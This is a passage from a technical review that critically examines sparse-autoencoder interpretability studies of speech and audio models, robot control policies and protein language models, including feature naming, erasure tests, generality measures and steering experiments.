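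The scoring favours long sounds. A feature with strength 1 throughout a clip scores 1, while a feature with strength 10 in 5 per cent of the clip has an average of 0.5 and scores 0.025. The method suits sounds such as rain or an engine, but would rarely pick the best clips for a phoneme or a cough. The experts also judged the names on the same clips used to generate them, and the names came from the 5,000 features whose clips were most alike. The ratings are good evidence that the captions were accurate, but weaker evidence that a name fits the feature's behaviour on other recordings.

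A model that can process speech well might name features better. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) gave text and audio examples directly to Gemini 3.0 Pro to name features in CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech model. CosyVoice3's language model first receives the text and then generates 25 speech tokens per second, so some features respond to text, some to speech and some to both. Gemini named each feature from its five strongest examples, using one-second clips for speech. It then rated how well the name fitted other examples, some from the same feature and some from different ones.

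The test measured how often Gemini would rate an example from the right feature higher than one from another feature. Guessing would score 0.5. In layer 20, the score was 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for speech features and 0.558 for mixed ones. Text and speech features came from the same dictionary, so a poor dictionary alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Either the speech features have less clear meanings, or Gemini is worse at describing and recognising them. Gemini did both the naming and the rating, so the test cannot separate these explanations, and Koriagin and colleagues call for human evaluation. Their inspection did find speech features for phonemes, laughter, stuttering and breaths, so SAEs can sometimes capture breathing, although the label search did not find it in Whisper or HuBERT.

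SAE work on Whisper has mostly studied the encoder. Sadov left out the decoder for simplicity, and *Analysis of Whisper Tiny using sparse autoencoders* leaves it to future work. That small study found features linked to accents but none that separated men's from women's voices. About half of its features were active at any time, so the code was hardly sparse, and the lack of a gender feature is weak evidence about Whisper. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, extended the work to the encoder of Whisper large-v3, aiming to make the model transcribe nonexistent speech less often. SAE research has therefore shown little so far about how Whisper turns features of sound into words.

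### Speech, music and noise across the layers

Aparin and colleagues also sorted features by the type of audio that activates them. They counted a feature as a speech feature if it was active more often on speech than on music or other sounds. They used two measures: the share of recordings in which the feature was active at least once, where the margin had to be at least 30 percentage points, and the share of frames in which it was active, where the margin had to be at least 4 points.

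Music features made up 20 to 28 per cent of Whisper's features when counted by recordings, and peaked around layer 5. By the same count, speech features peaked at about 13 per cent in the middle layers and fell to a few per cent by layer 7. But when counted by frames, speech features rose from about 2 to 3.5 per cent between layers 6 and 7. Aparin and colleagues suggest that some layers represent speech more locally, with features that respond to short stretches of it. HuBERT had more speech features than Whisper by recordings but fewer by frames. Neither model had many features for other sounds alone, because most features that responded to those sounds also responded to music.

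Counting by frames classes only a small share of features as speech features, partly because of the 4-point margin. A feature for a phoneme that takes up 3 per cent of speech could never reach that margin, even if it responded to nothing else. Many phoneme features must therefore be missed, so the figures are a poor guide to how much of Whisper is devoted to speech.

*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (Mariotte et al., 2025) compared layers by how well their SAE features predicted 88 measurable properties of the voice, such as loudness and pitch. It applied SAEs to HuBERT, WavLM (a similar speech model), and two models for music and general sound. The data were 10 hours of singing by 20 professionals, with each recording reduced to a single averaged vector. In HuBERT and WavLM, features from the early layers predicted pitch well. Formants, the resonances of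 the mouth and throat that distinguish vowels, were among the best-predicted properties only in the last layer. This agrees with earlier findings that information about phonemes is concentrated in late layers.

The SAEs did not make these properties easier to predict, but the predictions needed fewer SAE features than coordinates of the original activation. Mariotte and colleagues point out that this is expected, because a code that keeps the same information with fewer active numbers must carry more of it in each one. Having fewer features to inspect still helps in practice. Properties that varied in more complicated ways needed more features, so a short name is more likely to fit a simple property than a complex one.

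### Removing a vowel or an accent

If a feature is correctly named "the vowel A", removing it should make that vowel hard to recognise. Aparin and colleagues tested this on recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. They ranked the features of HuBERT's last layer by Fisher score, which is high when the difference between a feature's average for A and its average for the other letters is large relative to its variation within each group. They then removed features in that order, repeatedly training a new classifier on the rest.

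Erasing the vowel A almost completely required removing 1,152 of the 6,144 features, or 19 per cent. The classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27 per cent of the features were removed, so the features are at least partly specific to one vowel. In a similar test with five English accents, erasing the accent required removing about 2,000 features. Aparin and colleagues contrast this with text models, where erasing a concept such as gender or occupation required removing only tens of features.

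One or two features are enough to recognise a vowel, but erasing it takes more than a thousand, because a classifier can combine many weak clues. Suppose 1,000 features each differ between A and the other letters by only a tenth of a standard deviation. A classifier using any one of them could choose correctly between two equally common groups 52 per cent of the time. If the features vary independently, a classifier using all 1,000 could be right 94 per cent of the time. Features for loudness or the length of a sound could provide such clues, although nobody would name them after the vowel.

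The number also depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing only 160 to 400 features erased A. Aparin and colleagues prefer the result without the penalty, because a penalised classifier may miss information that remains. But they had more features than training recordings, and they report that the unpenalised classifier was numerically unstable. So the comparison with text is loose unless both tests use the same kind of classifier and the same standard for erasure.

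Aparin and colleagues attribute the high numbers to redundant features and to speech traits being spread over many cues. The second reason is convincing for accent, which affects vowels, consonants, rhythm and intonation. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) also offers support, using a method without SAEs. It looked for the parts of two audio language models responsible for their answers. When it kept the same share of parts for audio and text input, the model's behaviour was generally less well preserved on audio, which suggests that audio processing involves more of the network.

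Alternatively, the dictionary may have split a simple trait into many features. The formants of a vowel vary continuously from one speaker to another, so an SAE may need many narrow features to cover them, as with the angle of a robot's wrist. Only about 220 to 230 features in the last layers of each model are duplicates, but this does not rule out splitting. If one feature responds to A in low voices and another to A in high voices, they are never on together, so a test for duplicates will not connect them.

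The count alone doesn't show which of these readings is right, because it depends on how the dictionary divides the information. A linear classifier cannot separate two groups whose averages are equal. Removing one direction from its input vectors, the difference between the average for A and the average for the other letters, would therefore stop it from detecting A on those recordings. Doing the same for five accents would require removing at most four directions. Information may thus occupy very few directions in the activation even if erasing it takes a thousand features.

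In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues compared seven audio encoders and found that SAEs spread information more widely in some than in others. In CLAP, a model trained to match sounds with text, about eight features on average carried the evidence for a label. In speech encoders, the evidence was spread over larger sets of features with more mixed meanings. The speech encoders might really use more cues, or their dictionaries might be worse and split one cue across several features. Many cues seem the likelier explanation for accent, while splitting seems likelier for a single vowel. Repeating the removal test with dictionaries of several sizes would help tell these apart, because if splitting is the cause, the test should need many more removals with a larger dictionary.

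### Accent in audio codecs

Many systems that generate speech take their tokens from neural audio codecs, which are audio compressors such as EnCodec. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how four codecs represent accent. They averaged each recording into one vector, trained SAEs on these vectors, and trained classifiers to tell North American from British speakers.

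They also split the SAE's code into two parts. One recorded only which features were active. The other listed the strengths of the active features from largest to smallest, without recording which feature each belonged to. The table gives a classifier's F1 on the original vector, as a percentage averaged over the two accents. It also gives the change in percentage points when the classifier used the SAE's code instead. In these SAEs, the number of active features was 5 per cent of the vector's width, and the dictionary was twice as wide as the vector.

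| Codec | F1 on original vector | Change, full code | Change, only which features are on | Change, only strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (6 kilobits per second) | 80.2 | −17.3 | −39.1 | −19.6 |
| DAC | 79.7 | −5.6 | −9.8 | −5.0 |
| Mimi | 88.8 | −6.4 | −8.1 | −38.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.4 | −4.5 | −7.2 | −23.8 |

For Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, a classifier does almost as well knowing only which features are active as it does with the whole code. These codecs were trained to imitate WavLM and HuBERT, which may explain why particular features correspond to particular ways of speaking. For EnCodec, the list of active features is useless. Using it alone lowers F1 by 39.1 points to 41.1, the same score a classifier gets by always answering "North American", which is correct for about 70 per cent of the test recordings.

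The strangest result is for DAC, where the sorted feature strengths alone predict accent about as well as the full code. Feature names cannot explain this, because sorting removes the information about which features are on. The recordings come from 11 datasets, so the strengths may partly reflect differences in microphones or background noise between datasets with different accents. Testing the classifier on a dataset left out of training would show whether they do.

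Wang and colleagues treat a small loss of F1 as a sign that a codec is interpretable, although it shows only that the SAE has kept the information. The comparison also puts EnCodec at a disadvantage because its vectors have 128 coordinates, so only 7 features were active, compared with 52 for DAC. This cannot fully explain EnCodec's loss, because a version with stronger compression lost only 7.3 points with the same number of features.

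*Exploration toward Age, Gender, and Accent Steering* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, looked for individual features by comparing how often each was active in two groups of speakers. Changing the 30 most typical features of each group shifted the accent that a classifier assigned to the reconstructed speech. Changing randomly chosen features had less effect in Mimi, the only codec where the team tried it. But changing the typical features generally also made the words harder for a speech recogniser to transcribe, so "accent" is at best an incomplete name for these features.

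### Features and brain activity

Aparin and colleagues also compared features with recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG) from 19 people listening to an audiobook. They used 15 minutes per person from a single electrode at the back of the head, and tested whether the signal followed a feature's activity with a delay of up to half a second. Of 1,000 features from each model, about 15 in HuBERT and 10 in Whisper correlated with the EEG signal at a statistically significant level after correction for the number of tests. Many of these features were active mostly on particular vowels.

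The correlation could arise because the brain signal and a vowel feature both follow the loudness of the speech, since vowels are usually louder than consonants. It therefore does not mean that the brain and the model process speech in the same way. Controlling for loudness would show whether the features help predict the brain signal beyond what loudness alone predicts.

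## Naming features in robot policies, and telling general features from memorised ones

Researchers can name a feature in a text model by reading the passages where it is strongest, or by using the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's direction by the output layer's matrix to show which words it makes more likely. Jin and colleagues argue that neither method transfers well to robot policies. π0.5's action expert outputs motor values and has no vocabulary. OpenVLA has a vocabulary, but it uses the same 256 bins for all seven dimensions of an action. A feature that favours bin 140 could move the arm sideways or turn the wrist, depending on which of the seven tokens the model is generating.

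Ordinary vocabulary words did not help much either. Jin and colleagues picked directions in π0.5's backbone that projected onto words such as "red" and "crimson" or "yellow" and "gold", then added them while a real robot approached coloured chips. The effects overlapped with those of random directions over ten attempts per condition.

A single camera image is also ambiguous, because a gripper just above a bowl may be about to grasp it or may have just released it. Researchers therefore compare a feature's activity over time with video, the arm's path, or facts a simulator records at every step.

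### Inspecting activation traces against video

Swann and colleagues label features by hand in three stages. They first pick a random episode and plot its 50 to 100 top features as rows of a heatmap, aligned with the camera images. Short, strong bursts when the robot grasps or places something, or when an object appears, suggest that a feature is general, meaning that it marks the same kind of event in many scenes. Nearly constant activity suggests that the feature is memorised, or tied to a few training episodes.

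The researchers then search the whole dataset for the time steps where the feature is strongest, and look at ten episodes with high peaks. A general feature should reach similar peaks in many episodes and tasks, while a memorised feature's peaks drop steeply after the top episode or the top few.

Finally, they label a feature general if its bursts match the same kind of event across the top episodes, the pattern recurs in further episodes, and the feature is active in a large part of the dataset. They label it memorised if its activity is sustained, its top episodes come from at most two scenes, and it is active in only a small part of the dataset. They leave out doubtful cases.

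One feature in layer 5 of π0.5's backbone switches on when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down. It switches on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another feature is active while the robot carries the object, and grows stronger as the object nears its destination. On DROID, one feature marks the transitions between parts of a task, and switched on 16 times while the robot moved eight bottles. Another responds to pinching thin objects such as plate edges and towels. It is about half as strong for cans and blocks, so it may represent how far the gripper is open.

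To estimate how many features people can interpret, Swann and colleagues drew 20 features from each of six dictionaries. They counted a feature as interpretable if its activity consistently matched an identifiable event or visual state. By this standard, 95 of the 120 features (79 per cent) were interpretable, and the share ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across dictionaries. They judged the features themselves, by eye, so the result shows that people can find a description for most features, but not how well those descriptions would predict a feature's activity in new episodes. They also caution on their project page that a feature is not guaranteed to stand for a single concept.

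An interpretable feature need not be general. "On whenever this particular tabletop is in view" is a clear description of a memorised feature.

### Ranking features against events in the arm's motion

Inspecting features one by one is slow. Jin and colleagues instead begin with the events and score every live feature against them automatically.

They find the events from the path of the robot's hand. For each rollout, a program looks for the smallest set of time steps where joining the hand's positions with straight lines gives a path that stays within a fixed distance of the real one. These steps, called keyframes, tend to fall where the hand changes direction. A LIBERO rollout has about four keyframes on average, or six to seven in the group of longer tasks.

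They then group similar keyframes from different rollouts of the same task. When comparing keyframes, they give the most weight to five camera images around each keyframe, less to the hand's position and the gripper's state, and the least to how far the rollout has progressed. The images and timing help distinguish a grasp from a release at almost the same place. They discard groups that occur in fewer than half of a task's rollouts, which leaves 35 to 61 recurring events for each set of ten LIBERO tasks.

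The score measures whether a feature's activity changes at an event. Jin and colleagues take the five steps on either side of each keyframe and compare the feature's strengths with three templates: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. They shift each template so that its values add up to zero, and scale it to length one. With only one step on either side, the pulse template would be

(−0.41, 0.82, −0.41)

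A feature with strengths (0, 6, 0) scores 0.82 × 6 = 4.9 on this template. A feature that is always on, with strengths (6, 6, 6), scores 0 on all three templates, even though it is on during the event.

They average the scores within each rollout, keep the best template, and average again over rollouts and then over all events. If a feature responds to only one of 36 events, its overall score is a thirty-sixth of its score for that event. The overall ranking therefore favours features that respond to many events, but a feature that responds very strongly to a few can also rank highly, because the score is not adjusted for how strongly a feature usually responds.

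This procedure ranks features but does not name them. For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues also had the vision-language model Gemini 3.1 Pro describe each event in a short phrase, but these phrases do not name the features or affect the scores. They say the meaning of individual features remains unclear. The method also misses events that do not change the hand's path, such as an object slipping in the gripper. It is most useful for choosing which features to test by intervention. In OpenVLA, switching off the method's top-ranked features reduced success more than switching off features chosen for their average strength.

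### Keeping only names that hold on unseen episodes

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) choose the list of possible feature names before they look at any feature. Their method, MIND, uses state concepts, which describe the present, such as "the bowl is grasped", and decision concepts, which describe the coming action, such as "the gripper closes next". The simulator records which concepts are true in each frame. On a physical robot, the labels come from the arm's joints, sensors in the hand and the outlines of objects in the camera images.

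They train the SAE on separate tokens, with an expansion factor of 4. A feature fires at a position if its activation exceeds a threshold, and they try thresholds of 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the feature's maximum. They score each concept by precision and recall, as Simon and Zou did for proteins, but define recall as the share of the concept's positions where the feature fires. A concept can name a feature if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05, and the feature fires at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, they use the one with the highest recall.

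The name and the level then stay fixed while the name is tested on other episodes. The name holds if it meets the same requirements there, the firings come from at least five episodes, and no single episode supplies more than half of them. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues chose names on nine tasks from 12 starting positions of the objects and robot. They tested the names on eight other starting positions and on a tenth task not used for the SAE or the names. For decision concepts, they also used steering to check that the policy uses the feature.

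On OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features kept a decision name at the unseen starting positions and 13 to 28 kept a state name, depending on the group of LIBERO tasks. No raw coordinate or random direction kept a name, and no feature did when the labels were shuffled, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Some features also kept their names on the tenth task.

On π0.5 in LIBERO, the features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw coordinates and 8 to 11 for random directions. On a physical robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, 28 backbone features kept their names. They covered 14 concepts, none of which the raw coordinates covered.

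The state names are more surprising than the movement names, because any working policy has to represent its next movement in every scene, even if it has memorised everything else.

A name can meet the rule even if the feature detects only a small part of the concept, because the rule requires high precision but little recall. Suppose a feature fires every time the gripper closes in one of the nine tasks and never at any other time. Its precision is 1 and its recall is about 1/9, or 0.11. In the test at unseen starting positions, its firings are spread over eight episodes, so the name "the gripper closes next" passes even though the feature is tied to one task. The name would fail only in the test on the tenth task.

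For π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues used one task from each group and tested the feature names only on new arrangements of that task's objects, so the test cannot distinguish general features from those tied to the task. Even a new task may reuse the same scene. According to Swann and colleagues, all ten tasks in LIBERO-Spatial take place in one basic scene, as do all ten in LIBERO-Object.

### Four measures of generality

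To classify thousands of features, Swann and colleagues turned their visual criteria into four measures. They count a feature as active wherever its strength exceeds a threshold. The last three measures are averages over the episodes in which the feature is active at least once:

coverage c = episodes in which the feature is active ÷ all episodes

onset count o = number of times it switches on in an episode

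run length r = average length of one active stretch ÷ length of the episode

magnitude a = highest strength in an episode

For LIBERO, they combined the measures as follows:

P(general) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = −4.20 + 1.89 o + 1.80 c + 0.52 a − 0.36 r

A feature with P above one half is more likely to be general than memorised. The table applies the formula to three invented features and one real one.

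| Feature | o | c | a | r | z | P(general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: three short bursts in almost every episode | 3 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.48 | 0.97 |
| Invented: on for most of the episode, in 1 per cent of episodes | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 | −2.10 | 0.11 |
| Invented: three short bursts, in 1 per cent of episodes | 3 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.85 |
| Real: on once near the start of most episodes | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.037 | 0.127 | −1.02 | 0.27 |

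The first two results are as expected, but the other two look wrong. A feature that appears in 1 per cent of episodes counts as general because it switches on three times in each of them. The real feature counts as memorised even though it is active in 73 per cent of episodes, whatever the scene or task. Swann and colleagues think it represents the robot's starting pose, and cite it as a general feature that the formula misses.

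Both errors arise because the formula gives so much weight to onsets. Each onset adds 1.89 to z, so going from one onset to three adds 3.78. Coverage has a similar weight, 1.80, but it can only range from 0 to 1, so it adds at most 1.80. This difference in range undermines Swann and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the similar weights, that onset count and coverage contribute almost equally.

They fitted the formula on only 30 hand-labelled features from one layer, 15 of each kind. When they left out each feature in turn and predicted its label from the rest, all 30 predictions were right. This was an easy test, because they had excluded doubtful features and had already used coverage and onset count to assign the labels. It gives little evidence of how well the formula classifies the many features between the two extremes.

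### How many features count as memorised

Swann and colleagues applied the formula to the live features in their dictionaries for π0.5's backbone and OpenVLA. They fitted a separate formula for DROID, again on 30 labelled features.

| Policy and data | Layers | Live features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 backbone, DROID | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
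| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0, 8, 16, 24, 31 | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

They consider the trend more informative than the absolute figures: features are more general when the training data are larger and more varied. That is plausible, since the 2,000 DROID episodes they analysed include 1,545 different tasks, compared with 40 in LIBERO and 10 in LIBERO-Goal. But training data are not the only difference in the comparison, because OpenVLA is also a different kind of policy. The paper's description of OpenVLA is also inconsistent, since the checkpoint is the one fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial but the activations come from LIBERO-Goal.

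The two π0.5 results depend on different formulas. For DROID, z = −1.78 + 0.74 o + 2.36 c + 0.35 a − 1.04 r, which gives less weight to onsets and more to coverage than the other formula does. A feature with the same four values as the starting-pose feature would get a P of 0.64 here and count as general. Some of the difference between 97 and 89 per cent may therefore come from the formulas. Applying each formula to both datasets would show how much.

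The DROID formula also misses general features. One feature in layer 5 is active when the robot grasps a metal, glass, paper or plastic lid. It was on in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid, and in 336 others, many of which also involved grasping a lid. But it switches on once per episode, stays on almost throughout, and has a coverage of only 0.226, so the formula gives it a P of 0.18. Swann and colleagues conclude that they probably undercounted general features.

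"Memorised" may also be too strong a word for what the formula detects. The measures only show that a feature is active in few episodes or for long stretches, not that the policy has stored particular demonstrations and replays them. A feature that responds to a certain table would give the same result, even though recognising a table is ordinary perception. The SAE could also be responsible, because it had more features than there were LIBERO episodes. It could reduce its loss by giving some features to single episodes, even if the policy represented those episodes in general terms.

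The same measures might show whether a policy becomes less general as it trains. Swann and colleagues compared versions of π0.5 after different amounts of fine-tuning on DROID. As training increased, coverage fell and run length rose, both signs of less general features. The trends reversed under knowledge insulation, a fine-tuning method meant to preserve a model's existing abilities.

The differences are small, however. The median P(general) in layer 5 was 0.190 after 10,000 steps, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000, compared with 0.206 under knowledge insulation. Almost all the decline came before step 30,000. Swann and colleagues say the results only "weakly suggest" that the measures could track generality during training. A stronger test would be whether versions with a higher median also succeed more often in new scenes.

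### Does averaging produce the memorised features?

Ahmed and colleagues dispute the finding that most features are memorised. They attribute it to two choices by Swann and colleagues: training the SAE on the average over all tokens, and naming features by inspection without testing the names on other episodes. They write that an SAE trained on separate tokens, with names that must pass such a test, "extracts many general basis features from VLA policies".

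The criticism of the names is only partly fair. Swann and colleagues did require a general feature's pattern to recur in further episodes, but they checked this by eye and did not score it. Untested names also cannot by themselves explain the high share of memorised features, because the formula uses only the four measures.

Averaging is a more likely cause, because it weakens features that are active at only a few tokens. Ahmed and colleagues found such features in π0.5. When one of them fired on a patch of the camera image, that patch showed the basket 92 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a guess based on the patch's position. An SAE trained on averages cannot have such a feature, because averaging discards which patch each activation came from.

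General features may still be rare. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary (0.4 per cent) kept the names MIND gave them at unseen starting positions. Swann and colleagues classed 42 of 9,389 OpenVLA features as general, which is also 0.4 per cent. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because MIND misses general features that don't match a concept on its list, and some of the features it names may be tied to one task. Still, its results are consistent with the claim that most of OpenVLA's features are narrow.

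More of π0.5's features received names. MIND's failure alarm uses 2,503 features from three layers of the action expert (at most 20 per cent of the dictionaries there) and 1,922 from three layers of the backbone (at most 8 per cent). These features cover only 31 concepts, so many share a name, and this count includes names that did not have to pass the test on other episodes.

Swann and colleagues also trained SAEs with a separate vector for each word, and found fewer than ten general features per layer. The words that activated these features most were often "the" or "and". This suggests that averaging isn't the only reason general features are rare, but most of the tokens come from the images, which they still averaged, and they suspect that the SAEs needed more data.

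Jin and colleagues, who did not average, found signs that their features are shared between tasks. Switching off features picked for events in one task lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 17.8 percentage points on that task and 17.3 on a different one. However, they picked the highest-scoring feature for each event, so the result does not show whether the typical feature is shared.

The share of memorised features also varies widely with the policy and the method of classification. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) reused the four measures on seven policies, including some that also predict what the camera will see next. It added three measures of how well a feature predicts later activations and actions, and trained a new classifier on about 30 hand-labelled features per policy. The table gives the share of live features classed as memorised on LIBERO, for activations that represent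 the current image and for those that represent the action.

| Policy | Predicts future images or states | Current image | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | no | 67% | 52% |
| π0.5 | no | 64% | 44% |
| X-VLA | no | 99% | 37% |
| Cosmos Policy | yes, together with actions | 84% | 85% |
| LingBot-VA | yes, before acting | 10% | 30% |
| FastWAM | only in training | 25% | 76% |
| VLA-JEPA | only in training | 76% | 2% |

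For π0.5, the shares are far below the 97 per cent that Swann and colleagues found on LIBERO. Mai and colleagues also used a single vector per time step, so that choice alone does not produce a figure near 97 per cent. The two studies differ in layers, dictionary sizes and classifiers, any of which could explain the gap.

Some of the variation between policies probably comes from the test. LingBot-VA was tested only on the LIBERO group with the longest tasks, which give features more chances to switch on repeatedly and so look general. The 2 per cent figure for VLA-JEPA is based on only 92 live features. Mai and colleagues describe their labels as weak annotations, not ground truth.

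A direct comparison would settle most of the dispute. Researchers would train two SAEs of equal size on the same policy, layer and episodes, one on averages and one on separate tokens. They would then apply the four measures and MIND's naming test to both SAEs, and report the results as shares of all live features. They would also have to test on scenes that neither SAE had seen. If the share of general features were higher with separate tokens under both tests, averaging would be the main cause of the earlier finding. If the share depended only on which test was used, the disagreement would be mostly about what to call general. Ahmed and colleagues replaced several parts of their method to see what each contributes, but did not try an SAE trained on averages.

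## Intervening in protein and speech models

A feature's name summarises the inputs that activate it, but not how the network uses it. A feature that is active at every zinc-binding site might merely accompany another signal that drives the model's predictions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) raises this problem for text models, where labels are taken from the contexts that activate a feature most strongly. A causal test changes the feature while the network runs and measures how the output changes.

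### Changing one feature and keeping the error

The main protein studies use the error-keeping edit described earlier. For a single feature, its formula becomes very short. Suppose feature k has direction dₖ and strength fₖ, and a researcher sets the strength to c. The other features contribute the same amount before and after, so they cancel:

x_new = x + (x̂_edited − x̂) = x + (c − fₖ) dₖ

In the earlier example, x was (2.92, 4.06), and TopK left one feature on, with strength 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablating it (c = 0) subtracts (3, 4) and leaves (−0.08, 0.06), the part of x the SAE failed to reconstruct. Doubling it (c = 10) gives (5.92, 8.06). Full replacement would give (0, 0) for ablation and (6, 8) for doubling, and would mix the effect of changing the feature with the effect of losing the reconstruction error.

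Researchers call setting a feature to a fixed value clamping. Some multiply the strength instead, which has no effect where the feature is off.

Such an edit moves the activation along one direction and uses nothing else from the SAE's dictionary. Researchers can also find a direction without an SAE by subtracting the average activation for one group of inputs from the average for another, which gives a steering vector. Researchers disagree about which method works better for text models. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, contrary to an earlier benchmark. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction affects the output, but not that finding it required an SAE. Because any large enough change disturbs a network, a convincing test also needs to edit random features for comparison and check that the model keeps its other abilities.

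### Glycine at every third place

Simon and Zou found three features in ESM-2 that were active on the regularly spaced glycines of collagen-like proteins. They tested these features on the sequence MGPP[mask]PP. The masked residue is three places after the glycine (G), where a collagen-like repeat would have its next glycine.

They raised all three features at the visible glycine, keeping the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and changed nothing at the hidden position. Glycine became more probable at both positions. In a further test that covered several more repeats, the effect continued but weakened.

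By comparison, raising the three features that best matched glycine in general (F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86) made glycine more probable only at the edited position. An edit at one residue can affect the prediction at another only through the later layers, so those layers evidently use the periodic features, but not the general ones, to predict the residue three positions later. The features' activation patterns had suggested this difference.

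These tests cover only three features from a dictionary of 10,240, one simple repeating pattern, and the probability of one amino acid. Glycine followed by two prolines is also typical of collagen, so the sequence was already some evidence for another glycine before the edit. Simon and Zou chose this case because they could read the result from the predicted letters. For a binding site, no single letter's probability would show whether the edit had worked. They also point out that protein features are rarely active throughout a domain, so clamping a feature along a whole sequence, as researchers do with text, makes less sense for proteins.

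### A steered structure prediction

Parsan and colleagues steered a predicted structure instead. In the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, they found a feature that tracked how hydrophobic, or water-repelling, each residue is. They reduced this feature by subtracting a multiple of its direction from the activations for myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. ESMFold, which predicted the structure, still received the correct amino-acid sequence. The predicted structure's water-accessible surface grew by 31.5 per cent, from 8,370 to 11,009 square ångströms, and its backbone atoms typically moved by 2.76 ångströms.

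The direction of the change makes sense, because hydrophobic residues usually sit inside a folded protein and water-loving ones on its surface. Raising the feature made the model's predicted sequence more hydrophobic but changed the surface by at most 3 per cent, except at the highest strength. Parsan and colleagues also lowered four randomly chosen features. Three had no effect, and the fourth changed the surface by less than 1 per cent.

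The paper describes the disruption to the structure as minimal. But removing ESM-2's other layers, which the experiment also required, moved the structure by only 0.19 ångströms, so a shift of 2.76 ångströms is a considerable change of shape. The effects reported for the hydrophobicity feature are much larger in the comparison with random features, where the surface grows by 113 to 137 per cent. These figures probably come from sequences that the steered model had rewritten. A compact protein can hardly double its surface without largely unfolding, and the weakest setting had about the same effect as one ten times as strong. That looks more like a breakdown of the structure than gradual control over it.

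The steered structure is also wrong as a prediction, because the sequence is still that of ordinary myoglobin, whose structure is known. The experiment shows that ESMFold relies on this direction to predict which parts of a chain are buried, but it does not produce a new protein. It involves only one protein, and Parsan and colleagues concede that a linear probe or a smaller steered model might achieve the same result.

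### Generating sequences

To design a protein by steering, researchers have to turn the edited activations into a sequence. In *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025) did this with the smallest ESM-2 model and an SAE trained on about 15,000 proteins. Their target was the zinc finger, a small domain in which two cysteines and two histidines typically hold a zinc ion.

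They started from a random sequence of 22 to 60 residues. In each round, they replaced the target feature's strength f with a·f + b, added the reconstruction error back, and drew a new amino acid at every position from the model's predictions. They ran 100 rounds, each starting from the result of the one before, and kept the sequence on which the target feature was strongest. Six lengths, five values of a and six values of b gave 180 sequences.

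Raising the two features most closely associated with zinc fingers yielded 24 zinc-finger matches from an annotation program, but raising only the first yielded 3. The program found none with the unmodified model, a random feature or a random pair. ESMFold tended to predict two strands beside a helix for the steered sequences, as in a typical zinc finger. The random features are a good control for the general disturbance that editing causes. The lower count from the first feature alone shows that a feature can detect zinc fingers well without being an effective way to produce them.

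Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) reached a similar result with Simon and Zou's features in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*. For each of four structures, they clamped the feature with the highest F1 while generating sequences of 25 to 40 residues. A clamp of 1 is about the highest strength these features reach on real proteins. They also tried correcting the edited activations with a second network, trained on ESM-2's normal activations, which pulls each one back towards values the model usually produces. The table gives results for 100 sequences per setting.

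| Target and measure | No clamp | Clamp 1 | Clamp 5 | Corrected, no clamp | Corrected, clamp 1 | Corrected, clamp 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix: share of residues in a helix | 54% | 73% | 72% | 77% | 78% | 75% |
| Strand: share of residues in a strand | 0.1% | 2.9% | 11.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Coiled coil: share of sequences a detector accepts | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Zinc finger: share of sequences with any partial match | 65% | 82% | 82% | 67% | 91% | 93% |

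The zinc-finger feature had an F1 of 0.907, the highest of the four, but no sequence contained a complete zinc finger. The partial matches in the table are weak evidence, since 65 per cent of the sequences had one even when no feature was clamped. The apparent success with coiled coils, in which two or more helices wind around each other, is an error of the detector, which accepted long single helices.

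According to Hinjos and Urcelay, the failures occur because a clamp makes some amino acids more likely at each position but does not coordinate positions that are far apart. This can be enough for a helix, which depends mostly on neighbouring residues, but a zinc finger needs its cysteines and histidines at the right distances from one another. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini may have done better because each of their rounds built on the last, so the residues could adjust to one another. Hinjos and Urcelay sampled every sequence from scratch in each round, and they counted a zinc finger only if two detection methods agreed.

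Hinjos and Urcelay regard the helix as the one clear success, but the table gives reason to doubt this. Without the correction, the share of helix rises from 54 to 73 per cent at the first clamp and then stays level. They kept the last round when there was no clamp, but with a clamp they kept the best of 100 rounds, as judged by the feature's strength, and this difference could account for much of the gain. With the correction, the share is 77 per cent before any clamping, and no clamp raises it above 80. The strand feature is better evidence of a causal effect, because the share of strand grows with the strength of the clamp, although it remains low.

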